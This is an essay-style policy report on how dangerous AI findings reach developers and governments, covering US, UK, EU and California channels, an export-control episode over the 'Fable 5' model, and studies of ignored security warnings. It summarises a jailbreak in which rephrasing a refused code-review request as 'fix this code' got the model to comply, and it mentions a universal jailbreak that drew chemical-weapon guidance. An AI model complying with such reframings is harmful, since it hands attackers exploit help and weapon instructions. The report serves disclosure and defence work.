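| Astra | A small group of testers | Advanced cyber functions | 27 days from notice to release, no fixed end for the functions | OpenAI before release, the testers afterwards |

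The protein team had the easiest job. An attacker who wants a toxin from a designed sequence normally has to get the DNA made, and a few dozen companies do much of that work. Those companies could install better screening software without asking their customers to do anything. Glasswing's partners also control software that many people depend on, but they have to repair thousands of different flaws instead of one type of failure, and then wait for users to install each repair.

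Wittmann's protein team also measured the right thing, because it could run the same sequences through the software before and after the patch. OpenAI's search for misuse of GPT-2 couldn't show whether the delay had helped, since nobody can count attacks that didn't happen. Anthropic could do something similar to Wittmann's test by publishing the share of the flaws Glasswing found that had a patch, and the share of users who had installed the patch, by the time another company released a comparable model.

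In all of these cases the finder or developer mostly decided who heard first. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes a neutral "staged release board" that would choose who gets early access to a model. Outside testers could then publish unflattering results without fearing that the developer would drop them from the next round, a fear that OpenAI's contract for GPT-2 might well have encouraged. A board with no customers might also have considered the water companies sooner.

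However, it would let more people into the secret, and it would need time to learn enough about the finding to choose well. Those drawbacks are acceptable for a program like Glasswing, which runs for months and keeps adding members. They would have outweighed the benefits for the ricin test, where only a few companies made the software that needed fixing and Horvitz could call them himself.

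## How governments receive AI findings

By late 2026 the United States, Britain, the European Union and California each had some way of hearing about dangerous AI. Most of these channels are for the companies that build the models, and only California's is designed to take reports from any member of the public.

### CAISI

A developer that wants to show the US government a dangerous result would normally go to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in June 2025. According to FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*, its main work stayed much the same. It tests models and acts as the industry's primary contact in the government.

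By May 2026 CAISI had agreements with five American developers and had completed more than 40 evaluations of AI models. CAISI is a small office in the Commerce Department and can't judge every kind of weapon by itself, so it also works with a taskforce of specialists from other agencies.

If a developer's testers find that an unreleased model can coach a beginner through growing a dangerous germ, the developer can give CAISI access to the model. CAISI can then repeat the test and ask government biologists whether the model's instructions would work. The developer can respond by strengthening the safeguards or delaying the release, but the agreements are voluntary and CAISI can't require either.

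A university researcher who gets the same instructions from a model already on sale has no such agreement. Oduro (2025), in *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America’s Most Vulnerable*, objected that the renamed center had turned towards industry, whereas the old institute's mission included working with academia and civil society. Oduro was mostly concerned about bias and discrimination, but the change also matters to finders. Someone at CAISI may well read an email from a finder they don't know, but the center does not mainly exist to serve such people.

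CAISI is also short of money and stable leadership. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, published in November 2026, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and since then the head of CAISI's parent institute has also served as acting director. A finder who had built a relationship with either former director would have needed a new contact by the autumn.

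In June CAISI was told to stop publishing its assessments, and in August members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. The Associated Press then reported, citing two anonymous former officials, that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House didn't answer specific questions about this. Critics fear that officials could alter or mute the center's findings to please the technology industry, while others think that being closer to the president could bring it more attention and money. Both could happen, and a warning might reach a powerful official sooner while the public might be less likely to hear what CAISI had found.

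### The June 2026 order

The US government's newest arrangements are based on Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), provides for a testing framework for AI models and a clearinghouse for software flaws.

Under the framework, the government develops classified tests of how well a model can hack. The director of the NSA then decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model", meaning one capable enough to fall under the order. A developer can ask for a decision while it is still building the model. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the model's planned release to "other trusted partners", and can choose those partners together with officials.

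The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, though people often describe this as a review before public release. Under the order, the government would see a model like Mythos Preview before the companies in Glasswing did, and the public might get it months later or never. Thirty days is the maximum, so a developer that offered two days would still be within the order. The administration had earlier considered a 90-day period, according to Mondaq.

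The tests cover only hacking. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking wouldn't qualify, no matter what the developer had discovered about it. The order also gives CAISI a minor role. The Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA lead the work, and the Commerce Department's standards institute, which houses CAISI, is one of several bodies they must consult.

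This part of the order does not authorize compulsory licensing. But Mondaq suggests that taking part may become almost compulsory, because a developer that refuses could attract national security scrutiny and damage its reputation.

Officials had finished the framework by 3 August, and the White House planned to discuss it with companies the next day. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports that the official who confirmed this gave no details of the framework. Tucker (2026) reports in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* that many details were still confidential later that week. The companies at the meeting presumably know what they have agreed to, but an outside researcher can't look up what the government will do with a finding, or whether it would accept one from her.

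The order gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse for software flaws with the NSA, CISA, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. The clearinghouse is meant to avoid duplicate scanning of programs, check the flaws found, and help distribute patches. Its work resembles CERT/CC's. It is an obvious place to report a flaw that an AI model finds in a banking program, but it's unclear whether it would know how to handle a jailbreak.

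### Britain, the European Union and California

The UK AI Security Institute does much the same work as CAISI with a far larger budget. It was among the groups that tested Fable 5's safeguards before launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It isn't a regulator, so it relies on developers to give it access and can't stop a release. It funds outside researchers, but applying for a grant is a slow way to warn the institute about a dangerous finding.

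In the European Union, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. These are incidents that lead to harm such as death, serious property damage or serious disruption of critical infrastructure, so a jailbreak that a researcher finds but nobody has used does not count as a serious incident. Developers must also tell the Commission within two weeks when a model reaches the computing power threshold for stricter duties.

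Outsiders have a more limited route, through the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the Union. A researcher could take her finding to a member of the panel, but she would need to know one, or write to one and hope for a reply.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The office must also give the public a way to report these incidents.

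California's incident form is the closest thing to a public channel for reporting AI findings, but few research findings would qualify. Under the state's definition of an incident, someone must usually have been harmed already, so a new jailbreak discovered by a graduate student would usually count as a hazard, not an incident. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Outside researchers are unlikely to see that happen, because it would mostly take place inside the company.

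| Channel | Who can use it | What it covers | Compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Mainly developers with agreements | AI models, often before release | No |
| Framework under the June order | Developers | Models with advanced hacking ability | No |
| Treasury's clearinghouse | AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure | Flaws in software | No |
| UK AI Security Institute | Developers that give it access | Models and their safeguards | No |
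| EU AI Office | Developers, and a panel of experts | Serious incidents and large new models | Yes, for developers |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Developers and the public | Critical safety incidents | Yes, for developers |

### The Fable 5 order

The warning that led the US government to act against Fable 5 arrived outside all of these channels, by telephone.

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It released Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of partners for defensive work. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government of the release several times and that nobody had objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

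Amazon's researchers tested Fable 5 that week, found their jailbreak and promptly told Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that on Thursday Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak during a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos because of the danger to banks. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day, and also said he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading company's models.

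That account, from sources familiar with Amazon, makes the warning sound almost accidental, but other reports differ. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) says an unnamed source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Axios reports that Amazon called officials on Thursday night to share a written report, and that at least five other companies also called. Amazon says that governments often seek its advice on security and that it doesn't discuss the details.

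On Friday the government told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models. A source at Anthropic says the call came at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes. Lutnick's letter followed at 5:21 p.m. and required Anthropic to get government approval before letting any foreign national use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. American export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, and by about 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone.

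Ten days earlier, Trump had promised in a signed order that the new framework would not create compulsory licensing. The Commerce Department instead used export-control law, which the promise didn't cover. An administration official told Axios that any future model at the level of Mythos would have to go through the government.

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday. On 26 June the government let some American organizations use Mythos 5 again. According to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Lutnick wrote on 30 June that Anthropic no longer needed a license for either model. Fable 5 returned the next day, after controls that had lasted 18 days.

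### Three accounts of one report

David Sacks, a White House adviser, said on social media that a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had found the jailbreak. He said officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Officials told Politico that the controls were a last resort after hours of requests. A source familiar with the government's thinking complained to Axios of a "lack of seriousness" at Anthropic and said pausing access would have avoided the order.

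Anthropic said in its statement that the letter contained no specific details of the security concern, and that the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It had seen a demonstration that found a few minor, known flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic argued that if the government recalled every model with a weakness like this, no leading company could release anything. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process set out in law and based on technical facts.

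Katie Moussouris, the bug bounty pioneer, got a copy of the report from Anthropic. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explains that the researchers used code with known flaws and code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused when they asked it to "review the code for security issues", but complied when they asked it to "fix this code". After several manual steps, they turned the output into scripts for testing the patches. Moussouris considers this ordinary defensive work, and thinks Anthropic couldn't block it without making the model worse at repairing software.

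Moussouris's opinion is the most useful of the outside ones because she had read the report, and she said that Anthropic wasn't paying her (Willison, 2026). But Anthropic chose her, and by her own account she seemed to be the only outside expert who had seen it. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, organized an open letter against the controls, which nearly 150 security leaders signed (Axios, *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026). Moussouris says her colleagues hadn't read the report. Their signatures are good evidence that defenders wanted the model back, but not much evidence about how dangerous the jailbreak was.

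The government never published its evidence. Semafor reported that officials suspected that a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak, but it couldn't establish the basis for the suspicion, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised it with the company. The government may have known something that would make its decision more defensible. On the public evidence, Anthropic and Moussouris have the stronger case about the jailbreak itself, since Anthropic later got the same results from much weaker models.

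The government may also have lacked the legal authority to issue the order. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the order relied on powers that Congress never meant for publicly accessible AI systems, and that it was on "very shaky legal ground". Anthropic complied at once and the government lifted the order within three weeks, so no court had to decide whether it was lawful.

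People also disagree about why the controls ended. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* describes Anthropic's security commitments as given in exchange for lifting them. Anthropic presents the commitments as a mix of existing work and its own new proposals. They include letting the government test the safeguards as well as the model before release, telling officials quickly about significant jailbreaks, and taking part in the Treasury's clearinghouse. Lutnick wrote, in very vague terms, that the two weeks of work had ensured Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026).

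### A warning that travels by telephone

Jassy's call got a response within a day, which is far better than most finders manage. It also led Anthropic to train a new classifier, draft a severity scale with other companies, and open a reporting program that anyone can join, which a formal report might not have done. Personal contact therefore worked as a channel, if the only test is whether someone acts.

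But the warning reached a cabinet secretary before anyone in government had assessed it. Published accounts of those two days describe calls with the White House, the Treasury and the Commerce Department. They don't describe any role for CAISI, which had staff who could have run Amazon's prompts on older models to see whether Fable 5 had done anything those models couldn't. Anthropic said it had made such a comparison by Friday evening. A government tester might have needed a little longer, but waiting until Monday would probably have done little harm unless attackers were already using the jailbreak.

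A warning also tends to lose its qualifications as it passes to more senior people. Jassy said he was worried about all the leading models, but the government restricted only Anthropic's. This may have been deliberate, since officials said other models were less capable than Mythos. But the Amazon report described nothing that only Mythos could do, so the reason for singling out Anthropic must have come from outside the report.

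Jassy's call is better understood as the trigger than as the whole cause, because officials already had other concerns. The NSA had been pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite. Officials were also annoyed that Anthropic had added about 50 organizations to a list of 111 that they had approved for Mythos, including a South Korean telecommunications company that they suspected of links to China. A finder who calls an official can't know what concerns that official already has, and those concerns may matter more than anything in the finder's report.

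The finder also cannot control how the government responds. Nobody has established whether Jassy expected export controls. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and was one of the first companies in Glasswing, so it had good reasons not to want the model shut down. Some of its employees joked that the company had "snitched". Nolan reports that Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order could discourage AI companies from being open with the government. Less openness would be a serious harm to accept in order to stop a jailbreak of this kind.

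Finally, reporting findings through personal contacts works only for people who have them. Jassy was already on a call with the White House, and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft could similarly phone the heads of two DNA companies. A graduate student who had found a much more dangerous jailbreak would have had no such contacts. Governments that rely on such calls will hear about the findings of large companies, which aren't necessarily the most dangerous ones.

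### The 2024 plan for a coordinator

In June 2024, a proposal called *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* described how warnings could reach the US government without relying on personal contacts. It adapts the process for reporting software flaws to cover AI model capabilities, such as hacking, helping to make a weapon, or escaping human control.

A finder, who may be a developer, a government tester or an independent researcher, sends evidence of a dangerous AI ability to a coordinator inside the government. Reporting would be required by law for some finders and voluntary for others. The coordinator sorts the reports and passes the important ones to defenders, who are grouped by subject, with one agency leading each group. This is meant to give defenders as much time as possible before the public learns of the ability.

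For example, a developer might discover before release that its model is unusually good at breaking into industrial control systems. It would tell the coordinator, which would alert the cybersecurity group. The agencies in that group would test the model and work with the developer to use the same ability to find and fix security flaws in power stations and water plants. Cloud companies, which rent out the computing power that models run on, could add security or keep records of who is using what.

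In the proposal's other main example, which is harder, someone improves an open-source program for designing biological molecules, making it noticeably better at designing germs. Nobody can recall the copies already downloaded, but the coordinator could still tell health agencies, which could track such tools and gradually prepare countermeasures. This benefit is more modest, but it may be the best available for a method with no owner, and no channel that exists in late 2026 clearly offers it.

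More than two years later, the government has built some of the parts without connecting them.

| Part of the proposal | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| One government coordinator for dangerous abilities | Missing. CAISI deals with developers, and the Treasury's clearinghouse deals with software flaws |
| Stronger duties to report | Weaker at federal level. The EU and California require reports, mostly of incidents |
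| A lead agency for each type of danger | Partly built for hacking, where the June order names three |
| Money for government testing | $10 million a year for CAISI |
| A common language for reports | In draft, through FLARE-AI's form and Anthropic's severity scale |
| Ways for independent researchers to report to developers | Available at some companies |
| Working relationships between developers and defenders | Voluntary, through Glasswing, CAISI's agreements and Anthropic's promises |

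In 2024, an order by President Biden required developers of very large models to report test results to the federal government. The proposal would have strengthened this duty, but President Trump repealed the order.

The lack of a coordinator matters most. A finder now has to work out whether to report a result to CAISI, the Treasury, the NSA or California's government, and each may reasonably think the result belongs to another. If there had been a coordinator, Amazon could have sent its report to both Anthropic and the coordinator on the same day. CAISI could have tested the finding, and Bessent would have received the report with an assessment of its severity. He might still have wanted to restrict the model, given officials' other concerns, but Anthropic would at least have known what it was supposed to fix.

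A coordinator could also receive more reports than it can handle. The proposal notes that companies afraid of penalties may report everything, and that the CyberTipline, the American system for reporting child sexual abuse material, has struggled to manage what it receives. Experts interviewed for the proposal said definitions of a dangerous ability were too vague, and the proposal recommends agreeing on them. They are still vague outside hacking. An office with CAISI's budget would need to turn away many reports, and some of those would be important.

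### Reasons not to tell a government

A finder may decide against telling a government even if she knows exactly whom to call. She has four main things to worry about.

The most immediate risk is a leak. The June order requires suitable protection for models that developers share, including protection against dishonest insiders, but it doesn't specify what that protection is. The Treasury's clearinghouse would attract spies, as any central store of unpatched flaws would. The Fable 5 case suggests a less obvious risk, which is that a company punished in public has a strong reason to discuss the finding in public too. Journalists knew within a day of the order that Amazon was behind the report, and by 16 June *The Atlantic* had printed the prompt that worked. The prompt came from Moussouris, who had received the report from Anthropic. Anthropic's business depended on convincing people that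 the jailbreak was trivial. Publishing the prompt did little harm because Fable 5 was offline and the prompt was mild, but a serious jailbreak that worked on other companies' models could have done a lot.

A government might also use the finding itself. The June order gives the NSA, which spies on foreign networks, a role in the clearinghouse and in deciding which models to test. Under the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, US officials decide whether to tell a software maker about a flaw or keep it for intelligence work, and they do keep some. The clearinghouse is meant to get flaws patched, but the order doesn't forbid an agency from exploiting one first.

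The best protection is to tell the maker at the same time as the government, or slightly earlier. A flaw is of little use to spies once the maker has patched it and users have installed the patch. This protection doesn't exist for a method that nobody can patch, so a finder who objects to military use should probably hold back the details, as she would with DARPA. Foreign researchers must also consider that helping the American government defend its networks might help it attack their own countries' networks.

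The Fable 5 order did most to encourage the worry that politics will influence how governments act on AI findings. The administration had already fallen out with Anthropic when the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. It had labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a designation it had never before applied to an American business. Sacks denied that this dispute had anything to do with the export controls. Dean Ball, an AI policy expert who had briefly served in the administration, couldn't tell whether the controls were an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution. Outsiders have no good way to settle this. But even if the officials acted in good faith, researchers who find a flaw in a model now have to consider that the government might use their report against a company it dislikes, and they might wonder whether anybody will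 act on a report about a company it favors.

CAISI was supposed to help with this problem, because technical staff with no stake in the dispute could assess how serious a jailbreak was. Their impartiality is harder to believe if they report informally to the White House. Fixed rules would help more than relying on officials' good intentions. A law could require a technical assessment before any restriction and require officials to give the developer the evidence, with an exception for genuine emergencies. Anthropic asked for something similar in its statement, and although it was obviously acting in its own interest, the rule would protect its competitors equally well.

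The last difficulty is that the government keeps results secret, which makes the other difficulties harder to judge. It has some good reasons. A published assessment could help attackers find the model with the weakest safeguards, and developers who had seen the test questions could train their models to do well on them. Neither reason requires hiding everything. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, the government had pulled a model whose safeguards its own experts rated highly. But Anthropic, which was selling the model, is the public's only source for this, and CAISI no longer publishes assessments that could confirm or correct it.

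CAISI could release a short notice for each model it tests, much like Project Zero's, giving the date, the general subject and whether the developer has fixed what the testers found. A researcher who had sent in a warning could then see whether anyone had looked at the model since. At present she can't find this out from any of the American channels.

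## Why a report may get no answer from experts

Someone who reports a finding to a company or an expert and hears nothing doesn't know whether anyone read the message. It may be in a spam folder, or somebody may already be fixing the problem without telling them. Security researchers have measured how often warnings get lost, mostly by writing to thousands of website owners. There is much less evidence about reports of AI findings, and it comes from individual cases.

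### An email to xAI

In October 2025 Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers, reported a universal jailbreak to xAI (now SpaceXAI). The company's bounty program excludes problems with its models, and he wrote to the email address it gives for them. He attached screenshots of several very harmful answers, including one, partly redacted, that gave step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He says in an article with Gleave that he got only an automated response.

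Only Barton-Cooper's account is public, and xAI may have improved its safeguards without telling him. But he couldn't know whether the weakness remained or whether he should warn someone else.

He at least had an address to send his report to, unlike someone with a jailbreak of Meta's models or a method that no one owns. *Vulnerability Disclosure or Notification?* (2025) reports that academic security researchers find it particularly hard to get reliable contact details, because so many organizations may have the same flaw.

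An automated reply does not show that anyone will read the report or act on it. Google warns users of its form for reporting unlawful content that submitting it "does not guarantee that any action will be taken."

Even if someone opens the email, they may be unable to judge it. A person who handles stolen accounts can't necessarily tell a working recipe for a nerve agent from plausible nonsense. Blacking out the dangerous parts makes the report harder to judge, but if the finder leaves them in, she is emailing weapon instructions to a shared inbox. The report needs to reach a chemist, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave say developers often provide no clear way to get a jailbreak to the right team. The two have had to contact people they knew on those teams.

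A reader who understands the report may still doubt the sender, especially an unknown one who wants money or a meeting. Even a reader who believes the sender may have no authority to act. A junior engineer can't postpone a release, and an outside expert can usually only forward the message to somebody else, who may not act on it either.

Finally, a company may have legal reasons not to reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote legal scholars who warned in 2024 that developers might avoid documenting the risks of their models, since "creating such a record might later help plaintiffs establish negligence." They infer that developers have an incentive not to acknowledge jailbreak reports. As evidence that liability worries developers, they cite OpenAI's April 2026 testimony for a bill limiting liability for mass harm from advanced AI, though OpenAI later backed away from it.

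This shows that OpenAI cared about liability, but not that any company ignored a report because of it. Ignoring a report also seems a poor legal defense, because the finder keeps a copy of her email and the automated reply helps show that it arrived. An overworked safety team is at least as likely an explanation for what happened to Barton-Cooper.

### Warnings to thousands of websites

Strangers also send website owners unsolicited reports of security flaws. Researchers can check from outside whether a site is still vulnerable, so they can measure the effect of a warning even if nobody replies.

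Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues, in *Hey, You Have a Problem* (2016), found 44,790 vulnerable websites. Most used the publishing software WordPress and had flaws that newer versions had already fixed. The other 925 were popular sites whose owners, as far as the researchers knew, hadn't heard about the flaws. The researchers randomly divided the sites into five equal groups, wrote to four of them by different routes, and sent reminders after two and four weeks. They didn't contact the fifth group until the experiment was over. Each message linked to a technical report, so the researchers could see who opened it.

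| Route | WordPress: report opened | WordPress: flaw fixed | Popular sites: report opened | Popular sites: flaw fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard addresses, such as security@ | 3.1% | 25.1% | 20.0% | 13.5% |
| Contact in the domain register | 6.3% | 26.5% | 16.2% | 11.4% |
| Hosting company | 5.4% | 25.8% | 14.1% | 8.6% |
| National response teams and security groups | 6.9% | 25.9% | 37.8% | 16.8% |
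| No message | – | 23.3% | – | 2.2% |

The warnings made little difference to the WordPress sites, many of which got a routine update during the experiment anyway, but a much larger difference to the popular sites, whose owners had no other reason to act.

Most reports failed before anyone read them. Recipients opened only 2,064 of 35,832 reports (5.8%), but when they did, the flaw disappeared about 40% of the time. For half of the WordPress sites in the first group, every email bounced.

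Going through organizations that already knew the site owners helped less than one might expect. Of the 20 national response teams, 18 reacted, but 10 of those never opened a report, and the researchers suspect they didn't pass the warnings on. The five largest hosting companies, responsible for 2,082 of the sites, didn't open any either. On the second day, another hosting company threatened to sue the researchers' university.

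The best results on the popular sites depended heavily on Ops-T, a closed community of vetted security professionals, which accounted for 36 of the 70 reports opened by that route. A finder who didn't know a member couldn't have used it.

*You've Got Vulnerability* (Li, Durumeric and colleagues, 2016) describes a similar experiment on network operators, some of whom had exposed industrial control systems to the internet. Warnings again helped only a little. Writing to the operators directly worked better than going through intermediaries, many of which didn't forward the information.

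### Where the messages went

In *Didn't You Hear Me?* (2018), Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues tried to find out at what point warnings to website owners were failing. They studied more than 24,000 sites that either ran an outdated version of WordPress or had accidentally made their source code public. They tested six versions of a warning email and left one group uncontacted. After six weeks, about 24% of the contacted owners with exposed code had fixed the problem, compared with 13% of those who weren't contacted.

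An internet standard reserves the address security@ for security reports. In the first round, 85% of the emails sent to that address bounced, and spam filters probably stopped many others. The emails to one group contained an image that let the researchers see when somebody opened them. Owners with exposed code opened about 10% of the messages sent to Google's mail servers, compared with 45% at Microsoft's and 37% elsewhere.

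Only 15% to 26% of the people who opened the email looked at the report. When the problem was exposed code, at least 72% of those who looked fixed it in every group. About a third of the WordPress owners who looked fixed their flaw. Some of the others told the researchers that the flaw didn't seem worth fixing or that an update might break their site.

The researchers then looked for other ways to reach 970 sites that had shown no reaction. They contacted 364 of them by letter, telephone, web form, social media or an email address they found by hand. None of the 91 email addresses led to an opened report. Letters and phone calls worked better, and 12 of the 50 owners with exposed code whom they contacted that way opened the report. The effort took about 60 hours and ended with 19 repaired sites. Someone with thousands of small results doesn't have time for this, but a finder with one serious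 result can easily make a few phone calls.

The researchers also sent the owners a survey, and many of the answers were about trust. Several people had thought the warning was spam or an attempt to steal their passwords. One American had never heard of Saarland University, where most of the researchers worked. Others disliked being asked to click on a link, and some had dealt with people who hounded them for payment or used a security warning as a sales pitch. A digital signature proving who had sent the email didn't improve the results, presumably because the owners still didn't know the sender.

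The survey isn't strong evidence, because most of the 193 people who completed it had read the report and fixed their site. In an earlier experiment with 480 contacts, other researchers found no clear effect from the sender's reputation. *Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web* (Maass, Stöver and colleagues, 2021) also lists mistrust among the problems in earlier campaigns, along with unreachable owners and flaws that didn't seem important.

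In response to these disappointing results, *Tell Me You Fixed It* (Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, 2019) studied compulsion instead, quarantining vulnerable devices until their owners fixed them. The US government's order against Fable 5 worked similarly, and Anthropic noticed it. But a finder can't quarantine anything herself, so she first has to persuade somebody who can.

The percentages don't carry over to AI. An AI company has security staff, unlike the owner of a neglected blog, and instructions for a chemical weapon are more alarming than an old copy of WordPress. But the reasons for failure probably still apply, particularly to individual experts, who have ordinary spam filters and have learned to distrust unexpected emails about urgent dangers.

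### One real report in twelve

Suppose an organization receives 1,000 reports of dangerous AI findings in a year, and 5 of them are real. A skilled first reader flags 90% of the real ones for a specialist and mistakenly flags 5% of the others.

The reader will flag 4.5 real reports on average and about 50 false ones, so only about one in twelve flagged reports is real. This happens even if she is careful, because there are so many false reports that a small error rate makes her flag far more of them than there are real ones to find.

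The numbers in the table are invented, but they show how much the volume and quality of the reports matter. The last row assumes the specialist needs four hours for each flagged report.

| | 1,000 reports | 10,000 reports | 1,000 reports with better evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real reports | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Real reports flagged | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| False reports flagged | about 50 (5%) | about 500 (5%) | about 10 (1%) |
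| Share of flagged reports that are real | 8% | 0.9% | 31% |
| Specialist's time per real finding | 48 hours | 448 hours | 13 hours |

Experts may leave a report unanswered partly because chatbots have made reports so easy to write. Producing several pages of technical detail about a flaw used to take some knowledge and effort, so a long, fluent report was some evidence that its sender had put in both. Now anyone can get those pages from a chatbot. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project behind curl, a widely used program for transferring data, ended its bug bounty in January 2026, largely because worthless reports, many of them AI-written, were wearing out the people who had to check them.

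Maintainers can't throw away every report an AI has written, because AI tools find a great many real flaws, so they need a quick way to test a claim. Some AI findings are easier to test than others. A developer can run a reported jailbreak on its own model in minutes and see whether the model answers when it should refuse, though an expert may still have to judge how dangerous the answer is. If somebody claims to have found a better way to train AI, checking the claim may take weeks.

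### A message in a bottle

In 2022 someone using the name D𝜋 posted a new kind of neural network on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write. He said he had spent 20,000 hours on it over six years. Nearly all modern AI systems learn by backpropagation, which calculates how much each connection contributed to an error and adjusts it accordingly. D𝜋's network instead raised or lowered the active connections by a fixed amount, and it learned only from the examples it was handling worst.

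He tested it on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with the pixels scrambled so that the network couldn't rely on shapes. The network got 98.9% of the digits right, which he described as state of the art. He included the code and presented the method as a possible first step towards general intelligence.

If he had been right, publication might have sped up AI development considerably. One commenter asked whether any procedure existed for responsibly disclosing a fundamental advance in AI, and whom to tell. Another suggested that MIRI should have a form or an email address for people who feared they had found one, along with hotlines to OpenAI and DeepMind. Someone else doubted that MIRI would do much with an idea for making AI more capable. The reply was that MIRI could pass the idea to researchers it trusted, and that an outsider could identify MIRI as a responsible intermediary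 more easily than those researchers.

D𝜋 himself didn't think he had anything dangerous. He replied that he had already disclosed the idea to everybody, and asked what responsibility that could involve.

He ends his post by calling it a "message in a bottle" and doesn't name anyone he had approached. In a follow-up, *SONN*, he said he had "tried so many things over the past four years" and had posted on LessWrong "to get to the source of one of the evidences; to no avail." He didn't say who that was. The collection of his comments, *All of D𝜋's Comments + Replies*, includes a polite New Year message asking for an opinion from someone who had worked on quantilisers, a mathematical idea he relied on. The collection doesn't name the recipient or show a reply.

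Other readers did look at his work. A forum member called lsusr ran the code, explained the method in *D𝜋′s Spiking Network*, and tried it on Fashion-MNIST at a commenter's suggestion. Fashion-MNIST has the same format as MNIST but contains pictures of clothes, which are harder to tell apart than digits. The network did badly on it with the original settings.

D𝜋 then changed two settings and got just under 90%. Commenters pointed out that a simple, old-fashioned network reached about 88%, and that the best systems exceeded 96%. He objected, fairly, that the best systems used knowledge about images that he had deliberately left out of his network. But his result was still only roughly level with the simple network's. The first verdict on Fashion-MNIST was too harsh, but the retest showed no sign of a breakthrough.

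An expert who ignored D𝜋's message would therefore have missed an interesting hobby project, but nothing dangerous. One case can't show how often unknown researchers are right, but this one does show that code other people can run can help get a stranger's work examined. D𝜋's code ran on other people's computers, and lsusr cited this as a reason to take the work seriously. D𝜋 got a fairly clear answer in the comments, although he had apparently failed to get one privately.

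If D𝜋's method had worked as well as he hoped and been dangerous, lsusr's public test would have been a disaster, because everyone would have had the code before anyone knew of the danger. Someone who finds such a method needs a person who will test it privately, and D𝜋's four years of trying suggest that such a person may be hard to find.

### Why each expert may be right not to answer

Suppose an expert needs four hours to examine a stranger's paper properly and, as in the earlier example, 5 in 1,000 papers contain something important. Finding one important paper would take 800 hours on average, or about five months of full-time work. Few people would do this unpaid on top of their own jobs, and it seems unfair to blame them.

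At $200 an hour, 800 hours of expert reading would cost $160,000. If an early warning about the one important paper prevented $10 million of damage, the reading would be worth more than sixty times its cost. But the expert does the work while other people avoid the damage, so each expert can sensibly decline, even though this leaves everybody worse off.

Writing to more experts only partly solves the problem. If ten experts each independently had a 10% chance of reading the paper, the chance that nobody read it would be about 35%. But experts ignore messages for similar reasons, such as an unfamiliar name or a claim to have overturned the whole field. If all ten use the same rule, that chance is closer to 90%. Each may also assume that one of the others has dealt with it.

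Experts may also avoid replying because even a polite refusal can start a long correspondence. A reply can also reveal information, since "please don't publish this" tells a stranger that the idea probably works. For a truly dangerous idea, the expert might do better to acknowledge every message in the same words and discuss the idea only after learning who the sender is.

Silence also affects what finders do next. An organization that ignores 1,000 reports because 995 are worthless saves a lot of time, but the finders who sent the other five may never write to it again. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that many people who find jailbreaks publish them on X rather than sign a bounty program's confidentiality agreement. They also cite Anthropic's warning that, without legitimate and well-paid channels, a malicious researcher may sell a jailbreak on the black market.

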